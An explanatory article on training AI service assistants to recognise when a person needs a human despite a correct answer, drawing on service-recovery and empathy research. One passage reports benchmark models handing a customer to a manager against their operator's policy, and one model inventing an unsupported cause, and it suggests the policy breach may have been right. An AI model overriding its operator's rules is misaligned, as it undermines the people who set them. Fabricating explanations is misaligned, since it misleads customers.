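# Training AI assistants to recognize when a person needs a human despite a correct answer

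## When a correct answer does not help

Chat assistants built on large language models answer many of the questions that people once took to a call center, a help desk or a friend. Even when an assistant's answer is correct, the person may still need a human because they are in distress, want someone to acknowledge a wrong, or need a decision from someone who has the authority to make it and will be accountable for it. Researchers who want these assistants to be dependable have paid less attention to this problem. They have mostly worked on preventing wrong answers and on getting an assistant to pass a question to a person when its own answer is likely to be wrong.

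Suppose an airline loses a suitcase containing letters that the passenger's father wrote before he died. The passenger asks about it in the chat on the airline's website, and an AI assistant replies with the rules. *Compensation for lost, damaged and delayed baggage*, from the Canadian Transportation Agency, sets out the rules for Canada. A bag counts as lost if it has not come back within 21 days, and the passenger should then file a claim as soon as possible because the airline may refuse a late one. For flights since December 28, 2024, the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, caps compensation at 1,519 Special Drawing Rights (an International Monetary Fund unit of account), or about 2,780 Canadian dollars. The airline must also refund any baggage fees. The assistant gets all of this right and explains where to send the claim.

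Now keep that reply fixed, word for word, and vary the passenger.

Suppose first that the passenger wants only the procedure. Perhaps they mourned years ago, or they are filling in the form on a lunch break and would rather not discuss their loss. The reply gives them everything they came for, and sympathy can get in the way. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) describes a customer who keeps asking for a refund amount while the agent keeps offering empathic statements, until the customer gets more annoyed and points out that they didn't ask for acknowledgment. The example is an illustration, not data, but most people who have used a help desk will recognize it.

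Suppose instead that the passenger is grieving and writes that the letters were the last thing they had in his handwriting. The ceiling of 2,780 dollars is still correct, but it addresses almost nothing in the message, and the passenger may even read it as a price put on the letters. This is a *distress case*, in which the person's emotional state needs attention and the information does not help with it.

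Or the passenger is writing for the third time. After the first message, an employee promised a call that never came. The second message got the same paragraph about Special Drawing Rights. The passenger already knows the limit and wants the airline to admit that it sent the bag to the wrong city and then ignored them. In a *grievance case* like this, someone has wronged the person, who wants the responsible party to say so and will judge that party on how fair the outcome, the process and the treatment were.

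Finally, the passenger may want an exception. They ask the airline to have someone search the unlabeled bags in its warehouse even though the file has closed, and to pay more than the limit if the letters are not found. The treaty caps what a passenger can demand, but the airline may choose to give more. Only an authorized employee can grant the request. This is an *accountability case*, in which someone has to make a decision and take responsibility for it.

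A real passenger may fit more than one of these cases. The person on their third message may also be grieving, and may ask for the warehouse search in that same message.

### What "correct" means

A correct answer here is accurate, complete and within policy. For a flight taken today, the figure of 1,519 is accurate and the older limit of 1,288 would be wrong. The answer is complete if it covers the question the passenger asked, including the deadline and the baggage fees. If "complete" meant covering everything the person needs, no correct answer could ever fail anyone, and the problem would disappear by definition. An assistant that leaves out the deadline has made an ordinary mistake, which a better answer would fix.

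An answer can comply with a company's policy even when the policy is stingy or unkind. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of service agents, includes the full policy for a simulated airline. The agent must deny requests that violate the policy, make no subjective comments, and offer compensation only if the customer asks for it. If an eligible customer complains about a cancelled flight, the agent can offer a certificate for $100 per passenger. If the complaint is about a delay, it can offer $50 per passenger, but only after changing or cancelling the booking. It can't offer compensation in any other situation. An agent that politely told our passenger the limit and declined to go further would be doing what its employer wanted.

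### Bots with staff behind them, and assistants without

How an assistant can help any of these passengers depends on where it runs. A company's service bot is usually a language model with the company's policy in its instructions and software tools for looking up and changing records. One of those tools transfers the customer to a person. In *τ²-Bench*, the agent calls this tool and then sends the customer a fixed message asking them to hold. Other companies involve staff before any transfer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied customer service on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, where a designated worker supervised each chat the AI handled, could step in at any time, and remained responsible for finishing the job.

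If the same passenger asks a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, it can explain the Montreal Convention as well as the airline's bot can, perhaps better. But it has no access to the baggage file and cannot transfer the conversation to anyone at the airline.

An assistant can therefore direct a person to human help in two ways. A *handoff* passes the conversation to a person who takes it over. Many sources call this escalation or transfer. In *SCOPE*, a method for turning written policies into programs that check compliance, Mazza and Levi (2026) count any reply that connects the user with a human agent as an instance of it. A *referral* points the person to somebody outside the conversation, such as a crisis line, a doctor, a friend or the airline's own complaints office, and leaves them to make contact. The service bot can do either, but the general assistant can only refer.

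A handoff can go wrong in two ways. In a *missed handoff*, the assistant keeps a conversation that a person should have taken over, as when the passenger on their third message gets the same paragraph again. In a *needless handoff*, the assistant passes on a conversation it could have finished well, and the passenger who wanted only the procedure has to wait in a queue to hear it from an employee. Needless handoffs also take up employees' time that other passengers need. Sometimes a handoff cannot help because no employee has the power to fix the problem either. In the *τ²-Bench* airline, for example, even a human agent cannot change the number of passengers on a booking.

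### Why confidence is not enough

Most handoff designs are based on the assistant's limits. The *τ²-Bench* agent must transfer a customer "if and only if" the request falls outside the actions it can take, and the telecom version of the policy adds that it should try its best to resolve the issue first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three conditions that can trigger an escalation: the agent has stopped making progress, is uncertain, or has reached the limit of its capabilities. These are all grounds for a *capability-based handoff*, which the assistant makes because it may be wrong or cannot do the task. In a *need-based handoff*, the assistant transfers the person because they need a human even though its answer is correct.

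Current models do well by the first standard. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on the ordinary *τ²-Bench* tasks as a baseline for another experiment, and the models scored between 85.6 and 91.4 percent. But we can learn very little about need-based handoff from those scores, because an agent that had answered the grieving passenger's question and then fetched a person would have broken a rule in the benchmark's policy.

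The gap is easiest to see in the simplest mathematical model of when to hand off. In *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), an agent estimates the probability p that its answer is correct. If w is the loss from a wrong answer and h is the loss from using a person's time, the average loss from acting is (1 − p)w, so the agent should hand off when p is below 1 − h/w. When the loss from a mistake is four times the loss from using a person's time, the threshold is 75 percent.

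In the lost bag example, the assistant gives all four passengers the same reply, and the reply is equally likely to be correct each time, say 98 percent. Any rule that depends on p alone must therefore treat them alike. A threshold of 75 percent keeps all four with the assistant, and a threshold of 99 percent hands all four to a human, including the passenger on the lunch break. No threshold separates them, and a better-calibrated estimate would not help, because p is the same for all four.

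DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume in their model that a correct action has no downside. That is reasonable for the decisions they studied, such as predicting whether a hotel guest will cancel or whether a lender will approve a loan. But it is false for a bereaved passenger, because a correct reply can do harm, or do nothing while the person waits for something else.

The request for an exception differs from a true capability case because better knowledge or tools would not remove the need for a person. A far more capable assistant would still lack the authority to spend the airline's money against the airline's rules. The company could delegate that authority to the software, up to some sum, but this would be a company decision and would require no improvement in the model. The request does resemble a capability case in that the assistant cannot order a warehouse search and so has met one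 of its limits. A system that tracks its permissions as well as its confidence could catch the request. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) provides for this by letting an agent decline a task because of an authority boundary, which it lists separately from insufficient evidence.

Existing evaluations could score the transfer of this passenger to a human differently, as an error or as good service. In *τ²-Bench*, the agent is instructed to deny any request that is against policy, which conflicts with a request for an exception. *AutoMetrics* (2025), a method for generating evaluation criteria automatically, contains a rubric for an airline agent that rewards transfers when a customer needs an exception or when the situation calls for human judgment, such as a personal emergency.

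To tell the four passengers apart, a system has to estimate something about the person as well as the answer. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* suggests estimating whether the customer needs to be heard or needs a concrete remedy, and handing off to a human when the system cannot tell reliably. This rule still depends on uncertainty, but about the passenger rather than the answer. Alibaba's system used a cruder version. Its monitoring software flagged chats in which the customer showed frustration or doubt about the service, as well as those that exceeded the AI's abilities.

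### Needing a person, or needing a better reply

Much of this has a rival explanation. Perhaps a machine could have given the grieving passenger what they needed by beginning its reply with the letters instead of the compensation limit. If that is generally true, training assistants to hand off more often would lengthen the queues without improving the bad replies.

Some evidence supports this. When Alibaba's AI finished a chat alone, customers came back about the same problem no more often than after comparable chats with a human worker, but they gave lower ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the AI's communication style. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) held the task fixed and varied the customer, much as the lost-bag example does. It tested 20 models on 132 customer-service cases with simulated customers who wanted different things from the exchange.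 Among the conversations assessed for whether the customer's needs were met, the 14 models in the main comparison completed the task in 6,632. In 2,720 of those, or 41 percent, they missed at least one need that the researchers had marked as critical.

Many of those needs could be met without a person. One type of customer doubted a fact they had just stated and wanted the agent to check it against the record, which would have taken only a database query. The agents met this need in 86 percent of the scored conversations where the policy already required the look-up, but in only 26 percent of the others, mostly because they accepted the customer's self-correction and moved on.

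A second result is harder to interpret. In one case the company had removed a service from a customer's plan by mistake. All 20 models found the error and restored the service, and then the customer asked why it had happened. Seventeen models passed her to a manager, while three told her it had been a system error and closed the case. Deng and colleagues mark the 17 handoffs as failures because the policy allows a manager only after a refusal, and they point out that the models already had a usable answer. Yet "it was an error" barely answers a customer who has asked for the cause. The language model that judged whether her need had been met gave full credit to only one of the three, and another of the three had added, with no evidence, that the removal happened during an update. A manager might have found out what happened. If the customer had a grievance and the company owed her an explanation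 that no tool contained, the 17 models may have been right to pass her to a manager, even though doing so broke the policy.

Language models played the customers in that experiment, so none of them had actually lost something like a parent's letters. The result therefore supports the rival explanation for everyday service, but much less for grief. The strength of the explanation probably also varies by passenger. A careful reply might help the grieving passenger a good deal. For the passenger writing a third time, it could at least recount the two earlier messages and say where the bag went, though that leaves open whether an admission from software counts as the airline's own. The explanation is weakest for the passenger who wants the warehouse searched, because an employee still has to decide whether to search it, and the reply can only be as good as that decision.

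## What people with a grievance want besides a remedy

For more than forty years, marketing researchers have studied people like the passenger on their third message. They use the term *service recovery* for what an organization does to put things right after failing a customer. Most of their work predates chatbots, but it helps show what a better reply could achieve. The researchers measure how much complainants care about what they receive, how the organization reaches its decision, and how its staff treat them.

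### From the complaint to the next booking

In the standard account, an organization responds to a complaint and the customer judges whether the response was fair. That judgment shapes how satisfied the customer is, which affects whether they stay loyal and what they tell other people. *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses* (Gelbrich and Roschk, 2011) sorts organizations' possible responses into compensation, employee behavior, and complaint-handling procedures.

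The customer's judgment of fairness matters as well as the refund, since two passengers can receive the same check and only one may feel cheated. Gelbrich and Roschk's statistical model explained 47 percent of the variation in satisfaction with the complaint handling when it included fairness judgments, but only 23 percent when it predicted satisfaction directly from the company's responses.

Customers judge fairness in three respects. The first, *distributive justice*, is the perceived fairness of the outcome. The passenger weighs what the airline pays against what they lost and the trouble they went to. Nobody can say what the letters were worth, so even the maximum payment may seem unfair.

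*Procedural justice* is the perceived fairness of the process. It depends on whether the customer can complain easily, has some say in how the company settles the complaint, and gets a decision in reasonable time. The airline's failure to call makes the process seem less fair, and would do so even if the airline paid the maximum tomorrow.

*Interactional justice* is how fairly a person feels they were treated, including politeness, respect and a willingness to share information. The paragraph our passenger received twice was polite, but repeating it suggested that nobody had read the passenger's second message. The paragraph also left out that the airline had sent the bag to the wrong city.

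Complainants' judgments of these kinds of fairness overlap, and in Gelbrich and Roschk's data each pair of ratings correlates at about 0.6. Compensation improves people's view of how the company treated them almost as much as it improves their view of the outcome, perhaps because a generous payment seems friendly. People may therefore also see an assistant as more courteous if it pays their claim promptly.

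### How much outcome, process and treatment matter

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, have tried to measure the three effects. *A Meta-Analysis of Satisfaction with Complaint Handling in Services* (Orsingher, Valentini and De Angelis, 2010) pooled 60 studies. Gelbrich and Roschk pooled 87, containing 95 independent samples and 28,826 participants. Both estimated path coefficients. A coefficient of 0.5 for the outcome means that if two customers give the same other fairness ratings but one rates the outcome one standard deviation higher, the model predicts that customer's satisfaction will be half a standard deviation higher.

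| Perceived fairness of | Satisfaction with complaint handling (60 studies) | Satisfaction with complaint handling (87 studies) | Overall satisfaction with the organization (87 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Treatment | 0.25 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.41 |
| Process | 0.09 | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.19 |

Outcome ranks first in two columns and treatment in the third. These results are consistent because customers were rating different things. Questions about satisfaction with complaint handling cover a single episode, while questions about overall satisfaction cover the customer's whole experience with the firm. Someone asked whether an airline settled a claim well will think mainly of the settlement, but someone asked what they think of the airline will also remember how its staff behaved.

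On complaint handling, both teams rank outcome first but disagree on whether treatment and process have any reliable effect. Gelbrich and Roschk attribute much of this disagreement to method. They tested significance with a sample size of 241, the median in their data, while the earlier team used 3,214, which makes even weak effects significant.

Treatment and outcome seem to matter about equally for overall satisfaction. Gelbrich and Roschk describe treatment as slightly more important, but the difference between 0.41 for treatment and 0.31 for outcome is not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

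Orsingher and colleagues found that satisfaction with complaint handling does not explain how fairness affects overall satisfaction or the intention to return. Gelbrich and Roschk likewise estimated that satisfaction with complaint handling had zero effect on overall satisfaction once their model included the fairness ratings. A passenger can accept that the airline settled the claim properly and still think badly of it.

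Courtesy does not replace a remedy, however. In Gelbrich and Roschk's model, loyalty depends on satisfaction with the complaint handling (0.30) and on overall satisfaction (0.56). Multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results gives a fair outcome a total effect on loyalty of about 0.34 (0.54 × 0.30 + 0.31 × 0.56). The same calculation gives 0.27 for treatment and 0.14 for process, so outcome has the largest effect on loyalty as well, though it is only slightly larger than the effect of treatment.

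"Outcome" also means more than money here. Gelbrich and Roschk classify an apology as a form of compensation, because a failure can make a customer lose face and an apology restores some of it. On that view, an airline that sent a bag to the wrong city owes the passenger an admission of the mistake as well as a check.

The effect of treatment depends on the type of complaint and the industry. Treatment had no effect on satisfaction with the complaint handling when the failure had cost the customer money. When it had not cost them money, the coefficient for treatment was 0.25, still below the 0.37 for outcome. Treatment also affected overall satisfaction more in service industries (0.46) than elsewhere (0.25), and in services it had a larger effect than outcome (0.28). These comparisons rest on few samples: seven with monetary complaints, six with nonmonetary ones, and four from outside services.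 Our passenger has both kinds of complaint against a service firm, since the lost bag cost them money and the unanswered messages did not.

Fair process looks like a weak predictor in all of these figures, but it is a stronger one when researchers ask about feelings. *Customers' emotions in service failure and recovery* (Valentini, Orsingher and Polyakova, 2020) pooled 89 samples from 72 papers. Positive emotions after a recovery correlated at 0.54 with a fair process and at 0.46 with either a fair outcome or fair treatment. Positive emotions were also more strongly linked to their correlates when the firm said how long the repair would take, though only 8 percent of the studies involved such a statement.

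Cash, by contrast, weakened the links between negative emotions and their correlates but did not affect the links for positive ones. Valentini and colleagues conclude that complainants end up "less angry but not happier." That goes a little further than their statistics, which measure the strength of correlations, not how angry or happy people were. Still, the finding about time is encouraging for assistants, since software can give a date as easily as an employee can. A date will not impress our passenger much, though, because the airline already promised them a call and failed to make it.

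### When a machine handles the complaint

If complainants care about how they are treated, it matters whether they accept good treatment from a machine. Researchers usually test this by asking participants to imagine a service failure and telling them that either a chatbot or an employee dealt with it.

*Who did what and when?* (Zhu, Zhang and Wu, 2023) reports two such experiments on hospitality services. Participants were less satisfied and less willing to return when a chatbot handled the recovery. The gap was larger for symbolic recovery, such as an apology, than for economic recovery, such as a refund. Participants' perceptions of the outcome and of how they were treated helped explain this pattern, which suggests that a chatbot's symbolic gesture seemed both less valuable and less considerate. But the chatbot did better at symbolic recovery when it acted immediately, which chatbots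 are good at.

Fürst, Trißler and colleagues (2025), in *Service recovery by AI or human agents*, found that the better choice of agent depends on the failure and the recovery strategy. They attribute the differences to how competent, benevolent and honest each agent seems.

*Is a Chatbot More Effective?* (2026) describes three experiments that varied what the customer had lost, whereas Zhu and colleagues varied what the company gave. A *utilitarian loss* is a loss of money, goods or time, and a *symbolic loss* is a loss of something like respect or status. The participants were Chinese, with an average age of about 24. The abstract reports 1,875 participants, but the valid samples for the three experiments (240, 520 and 995) add up to 1,755. Each participant read about a failure, then read that an employee or a chatbot had handled their complaint and provided an acceptable solution. They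 then rated their forgiveness on a seven-point scale.

| What went wrong | Loss | Forgiveness after an employee's recovery | Forgiveness after a chatbot's recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel attendant is cold and reluctant | Symbolic | 4.24 | 3.53 |
| Suitcase arrives at the hotel room damaged | Utilitarian | 4.39 | 4.32 |
| Taxi driver ignores a first request for air conditioning | Symbolic | 4.79 | 3.86 |
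| Taxi has no air conditioning or Wi-Fi | Utilitarian | 3.52 | 3.46 |
| Restaurant is curt on the phone | Symbolic, less severe | 4.57 | 3.45 |
| Free drink is missing from a takeaway order | Utilitarian, less severe | 4.47 | 4.71 |
| Restaurant scolds the customer and hangs up | Symbolic, more severe | 4.12 | 3.29 |
| Free drink and paid meal are both missing | Utilitarian, more severe | 4.48 | 3.69 |

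After every symbolic loss, participants forgave more readily when an employee had handled the complaint. In the taxi experiment, the employee scored 4.86 for emotional support after a symbolic loss, and the chatbot scored 3.55. The two did not differ reliably in how responsive they seemed. All participants read that the solution was acceptable, so the gap comes from something other than the remedy.

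After most utilitarian losses the chatbot did as well as the employee, and when only a free drink was missing it did slightly better. The paper reports that difference as not significant, but its test statistic (F = 5.73) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The hotel experiment has a similar mismatch, so the small differences in this study are less trustworthy than the large ones.

When the paid meal was also missing, participants again preferred the employee, even though the loss was utilitarian. The lost suitcase is also a utilitarian loss, so a company that considered only the type of loss would leave the passenger with the chatbot. *Is a Chatbot More Effective?* recommends a human for severe failures of either type. That would include the loss of the letters, if someone notices how much they mattered.

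AI replies have done best in a study of real complaints. In *When customers know it's AI*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected 18 complaints from food delivery platforms in China and the UK, along with the merchants' replies, and had a language model write an alternative reply to each. The 180 participants rated replies without knowing who had written them, and they preferred the model's. They were satisfied with the treatment in 70 percent of cases for the AI replies and 59 percent for the human ones, with the apology in 66 and 55 percent, and with the redress in 70 and 58 percent.

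The conditions of the comparison favored the model. Its prompt told it to attend to all three kinds of justice and to six elements of good recovery, including apology and redress. The merchants had no such list, and some of their replies were defensive. The model could also promise anything, because nobody had to pay for what it offered. When a customer had vomited after a meal, the merchant pointed them to a hotline, while the model offered an investigation, a refund and medical compensation. A company's bot with a fixed compensation policy could copy the tone of that reply but not the offer. Still, the result shows that a human reply can be poor and that people will notice.

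Participants then learned whether a human or an AI had written each reply and rated it again. Satisfaction with the human replies rose, with significant changes for apology, outcome, treatment and process. For the AI replies, only the rating of process changed significantly, and reactions were mixed. Knowing the source seems to have raised satisfaction with the human replies more than it lowered satisfaction with the AI replies.

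Hao and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that people turn against AI replies in emotionally charged cases once they know an AI wrote them. They could have tested this, because half of the complaints were routine and half were emotionally charged. But they report the ratings for all 18 complaints together, so the claim about emotional intensity remains a conjecture.

An apology from a machine can also make people more satisfied after poor service. Choi, Mattila and Bolton (2021), in *To Err Is Human(-oid)*, showed 205 participants an animation of a slow, inattentive hotel check-in by a robot. When a humanoid robot apologized, satisfaction rose from 3.58 to 4.51 on a seven-point scale. The same apology from a robot without humanlike features did not improve satisfaction (3.83 without it, 3.69 with it). Whether or not a machine can really apologize, these participants responded to the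 humanoid's apology as though it meant something, and they rated the robot as warmer for it.

An explanation worked in much the same way. In an experiment with 189 participants, a restaurant robot gave slow service and then, in one condition, said the power had been out that afternoon. The share of participants willing to return rose from 58 to 85 percent with the humanoid but hardly changed with the other robot. This matters for the passenger who wants to know what happened to the bag, because an honest explanation is part of fair treatment and does not always have to come from a person.

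In a final experiment with 212 participants, the robot apologized and then an employee either also apologized or simply welcomed the guest. The employee's apology raised satisfaction from 3.42 to 4.61 when the robot was not humanoid, but made no significant difference when the robot was humanoid. Choi and colleagues never tested an employee who handled the recovery alone, so their results do not show that a humanoid robot does as well as a person. A chat assistant has no face but writes much as a person does, so it is unclear which robot it resembles.

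Humanlike features can also make people more dissatisfied with poor service. In another of their experiments, participants were somewhat less satisfied when a humanoid robot gave inattentive service than when the other robot did, though the difference fell just short of significance. *Human vs. robot service provider agents in service failures* (2025) also reports that, after failures in how a service is delivered, people are more dissatisfied the more human the agent is. People may expect more consideration from something that looks or sounds human, and be more annoyed when they do not get it.

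### What imagined complaints can show

These experiments isolate a cause well. In the forgiveness study, participants were randomly assigned to read about either a chatbot or an employee. Within each scenario, both groups imagined the same failure and read that the solution was acceptable, so the difference in forgiveness is very likely due to the agent. Company records cannot easily show this, because employees tend to get the harder cases.

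The experiments are less good at measuring how much each thing matters to someone with a real complaint. Gelbrich and Roschk compared experiments with surveys. In surveys, process had a coefficient of 0.35 for overall satisfaction and outcome had 0.21, while in experiments process had no effect and outcome had 0.52. One plausible reason is that people imagining a scenario don't have to wait for a call that never comes. But the experiments also used more students, who care more about outcomes and less about process than other people do, so the method may not fully explain the difference.

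In surveys, a customer pleased with a refund may rate everything else about the company more highly, which makes it hard to tell what caused the satisfaction.

It is unclear whether this overstates or understates the gap between chatbots and employees. Valentini and colleagues found that experiments and student samples produce stronger correlations between emotions and other measures, which is a reason to expect smaller gaps in practice. But the stakes in these scenarios were low. The worst utilitarian loss in the forgiveness study was a missing takeaway meal, and the people who rated the food delivery replies had not eaten the food. Someone who has lost their father's letters might care much more about who answers. Field data, such as the customer ratings and repeat contacts from Alibaba, can help answer this question.

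The passenger on their third message also differs from the participants in the forgiveness study, who imagined getting an acceptable solution after their first complaint. The study therefore didn't test whether a chatbot or an employee could still repair the relationship after the company had ignored someone twice.

The experiments also leave some doubt about why people prefer an employee. Emotional support explains part of the preference in the forgiveness study. But participants may also have assumed that an employee could do things a chatbot could not, such as making sure the rude driver's manager heard about it, and the questionnaire had no question about this. The difference matters for a handoff because any sympathetic employee will do if people mainly want warmth, but one who can only repeat the compensation limit will let the passenger down again if they want someone with the power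 to act.

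## How distressed people respond to support from a machine or a person

Experiments on emotional support make the case for handing off the grieving passenger less clear, even though it should be the clearest case if people mainly want warmth from an employee. This is partly because the experiments measure three different things. Some compare how readers rate words written by a machine and by a person. Others test how ratings of the same words change when readers believe a machine wrote them. A few let people choose between a machine and a human. Readers can rate a machine's words higher even when most people would rather talk to a human.

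### Whose words people rate higher

In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) studied support for people facing online abuse. They collected 3,652 replies to six abusive comments, ranging from "You are a loser" to "You deserve to die." Laypeople wrote as if to a friend, mental health professionals wrote as if to a patient, and four language models produced the rest. Then 431 new participants imagined receiving one of the comments and asking for support. Each read three replies, one from a layperson, one from a professional and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

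On a seven-point scale, participants felt more heard after the model's reply (5.43) than after the layperson's (4.39) or the professional's (4.15). They also felt better able to cope (5.45, against 3.96 and 3.83). When they saw the three replies side by side, 68 percent preferred the model's, compared with about 33 percent expected by chance. After the severe comments, 81 percent preferred it.

Participants did not know that a machine had written any of the responses. The instructions said only that they had reached out for support and "received the following response," so many may have pictured a person. The 5.43 therefore reflects the wording and does not measure how heard people feel when they know they are talking to a chatbot.

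The professionals also worked at a disadvantage. They wrote a few lines to a patient they had never met, about a comment with no context, and could not ask a question and get an answer. The coping scale favored the models because it measured whether the reply helped the reader make a plan, and model replies contained an average of 5.6 coping strategies, compared with 1.3 in human replies. Still, the models' advantage remained when Bergner and colleagues controlled for length, and it was just as clear among the 239 participants who had experienced online abuse.

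*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people, in which readers preferred AI replies even to those of trained crisis responders. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites 19 comparisons that all favored AI, with a pooled average lead of 0.54 standard deviations.

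Gueorguieva and colleagues also found that the models usually restate what the person said, tell them that their feelings make sense, and then give advice and information. One template following this pattern fitted 83 to 90 percent of the model replies in their main sample and covered most of the text in those replies. Human replies varied more. On Reddit, 68 percent of them mentioned a similar experience of the writer's own. No model reply mentioned one in the sample where human annotators coded every reply.

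An airline could easily teach this formula to its employees as well as its bot. But these experiments mostly tested single replies, and a formula that comforts someone once may sound insincere by the third message.

### What a label does to the same words

Researchers show people the same kind of message and vary only who or what they say wrote it, to separate the effect of the stated source from that of the wording. The *source label effect* is the resulting change in how people judge the message.

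*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. The researchers told some that an AI was writing it and others that another participant was. In fact, a language model wrote every reply, with instructions to show understanding, shared feeling and concern.

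Participants who believed a person had written to them rated the reply 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than those who believed an AI had. They also reported more mutual warmth, energy and trust, by 0.43 standard deviations. Both effects are modest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.34 means a random person from the "human" group gives a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 60 percent of the time. Across the nine studies, the human label also led to more positive emotions and fewer negative ones, and the effect held for different models, reply lengths and delays.

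Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, replicated the result of the first experiment with a newer model and 272 participants. The gap was 0.47 for empathy and 0.37 for the measure of mutual warmth.

The label affects some kinds of empathy more than others. In a later experiment, Rubin and colleagues had the model write replies that emphasized understanding what the person felt, sharing the feeling, or caring about the person. According to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated the understanding replies almost the same under either label, but rated replies that expressed shared feeling or care higher when they thought a human had written them. Zhao's data show a similar but less clear pattern. The label had a significant effect on ratings of sharing and caring,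 while its effect on ratings of understanding fell just short of significance.

Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 chatbot users who had all perceived empathy from a chatbot. Most still thought an AI could not resonate with them emotionally or care about them. But they valued its understanding and help enough to tell it things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

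It is probably safe for a bot to show the grieving passenger that it understands what the letters were, but it should avoid claiming to be heartbroken.

Another pair of experiments seems at first to contradict Rubin and colleagues. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice for someone facing a breakup. People wrote half of the 100 texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half, and the authorship labels shown to participants were unrelated to the real authors. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on ratings of overall quality or of any kind of empathy. Participants rated GPT-4's texts higher for quality, understanding and concern, whoever they thought had written them.

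That null result is weaker than it looks. Festor and colleagues set a strict threshold for significance (p < 0.01), and the effect on overall quality would have passed the usual 0.05 (p = 0.038). Average ratings were lower under the AI label than under the human label on all four measures, for both human and model texts. Many participants had also barely noticed the label, and the researchers had to exclude 288 of the original 931 for failing to recall their instructions correctly.

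In the second experiment, with 500 participants, every page repeated the label and showed a matching icon. This time people noticed the label, and the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations and of emotional empathy by 0.21. Its effect on perceived concern narrowly missed the significance threshold (p = 0.012). Festor and colleagues conclude that language matters more than beliefs about authorship. Their results for overall quality support this, since the model's wording raised ratings by 0.53, about twice as much as the AI label lowered them.

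The drop in emotional empathy ratings also reflects less prejudice than it may appear to. Participants rated whether the author seemed to have "similar emotions or situations" to those of the person receiving the advice, and someone who believes the author is a machine has good reason to give a low rating.

Participants in the breakup study judged advice meant for somebody else, while those in the first study by Rubin and colleagues had just described something from their own lives and thought that someone was writing back. The writer's identity may therefore have mattered more to the second group, and it may matter still more to people in acute grief, whom neither team set out to recruit.

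The effect of labeling a reply as AI-written seems real but modest, and good wording can outweigh it. In two of the four experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, readers knew which replies came from an AI and still preferred them.

Rubin and colleagues found that when participants suspected, without any prompting, that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, they found it less empathic and less supportive. Zhao found no significant effect of this kind in a smaller sample. But *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar penalty. Readers rated medical advice as more empathic when it was labeled "human" than when it was labeled "AI", and a "human + AI" label did no better than "AI" alone. If a company's employees use AI to draft their messages, a passenger who waits for an employee and then suspects that the text came from a bot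 may gain little from the handoff.

### Whom people choose

Rubin and colleagues also let participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many preferred to wait. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, they expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them feel less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a fast reply or were curious.

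How long people would wait is harder to establish. Nautilus, a science magazine, reported from a talk by Anat Perry, one of the researchers, that 40 percent were willing to wait up to two years for a human. The other 60 percent wanted the chatbot's answer at once. No one could have waited two years during the experiment, so the 40 percent figure reflects what people said they would do. Call center waits are much shorter, but a passenger crying at the baggage desk may not want to wait even twenty minutes.

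Some participants chose to wait for a human to read what they had written, even though they would get no reply. Better-worded replies therefore cannot explain their choice.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on choice. In its first three studies, participants imagined a series of events. In one, which is close to our passenger's situation, you go to see your father to tell him at last how much you care about him, and find that he has died in his sleep. After each event, participants picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI," read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. In the fourth study, participants described six good and bad experiences of their own and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each. The researchers then obtained real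 replies to up to two of them.

| Participants and events | Who wrote the human replies | Share of choices for a human | AI's lead in ratings (points out of 7) | AI's lead in perceived effort (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults, imagined suffering | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 196 students, imagined suffering | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
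| 195 students, imagined good and bad events | Crisis responders and laypeople selected for empathy | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 148 adults, their own experiences | Other online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The ratings in the first row combine several measures, and the others measure how heard participants felt. In every study, people chose a human more often than chance would predict but rated the AI's replies higher. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review by the psychologist Desmond Ong and colleagues, finds the same tension across the field.

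The preference for humans is mild, at about six choices in ten, and varies considerably from person to person. In the study of real experiences, 48 percent of participants chose a human most of the time, 26 percent chose the AI most of the time, and the rest split their choices evenly. The AI's lead in the ratings was large over student assistants writing about invented events, but small over selected writers and over people responding to one real person's experience.

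People may choose human support even when they rate it lower because they value care that requires someone to give something up. Wenger and colleagues trace this proposal to Perry. A friend who sits with you for an evening could have done something else, so their staying is evidence that you matter to them. A chatbot gives up nothing by replying, so its reply is not evidence of a relationship.

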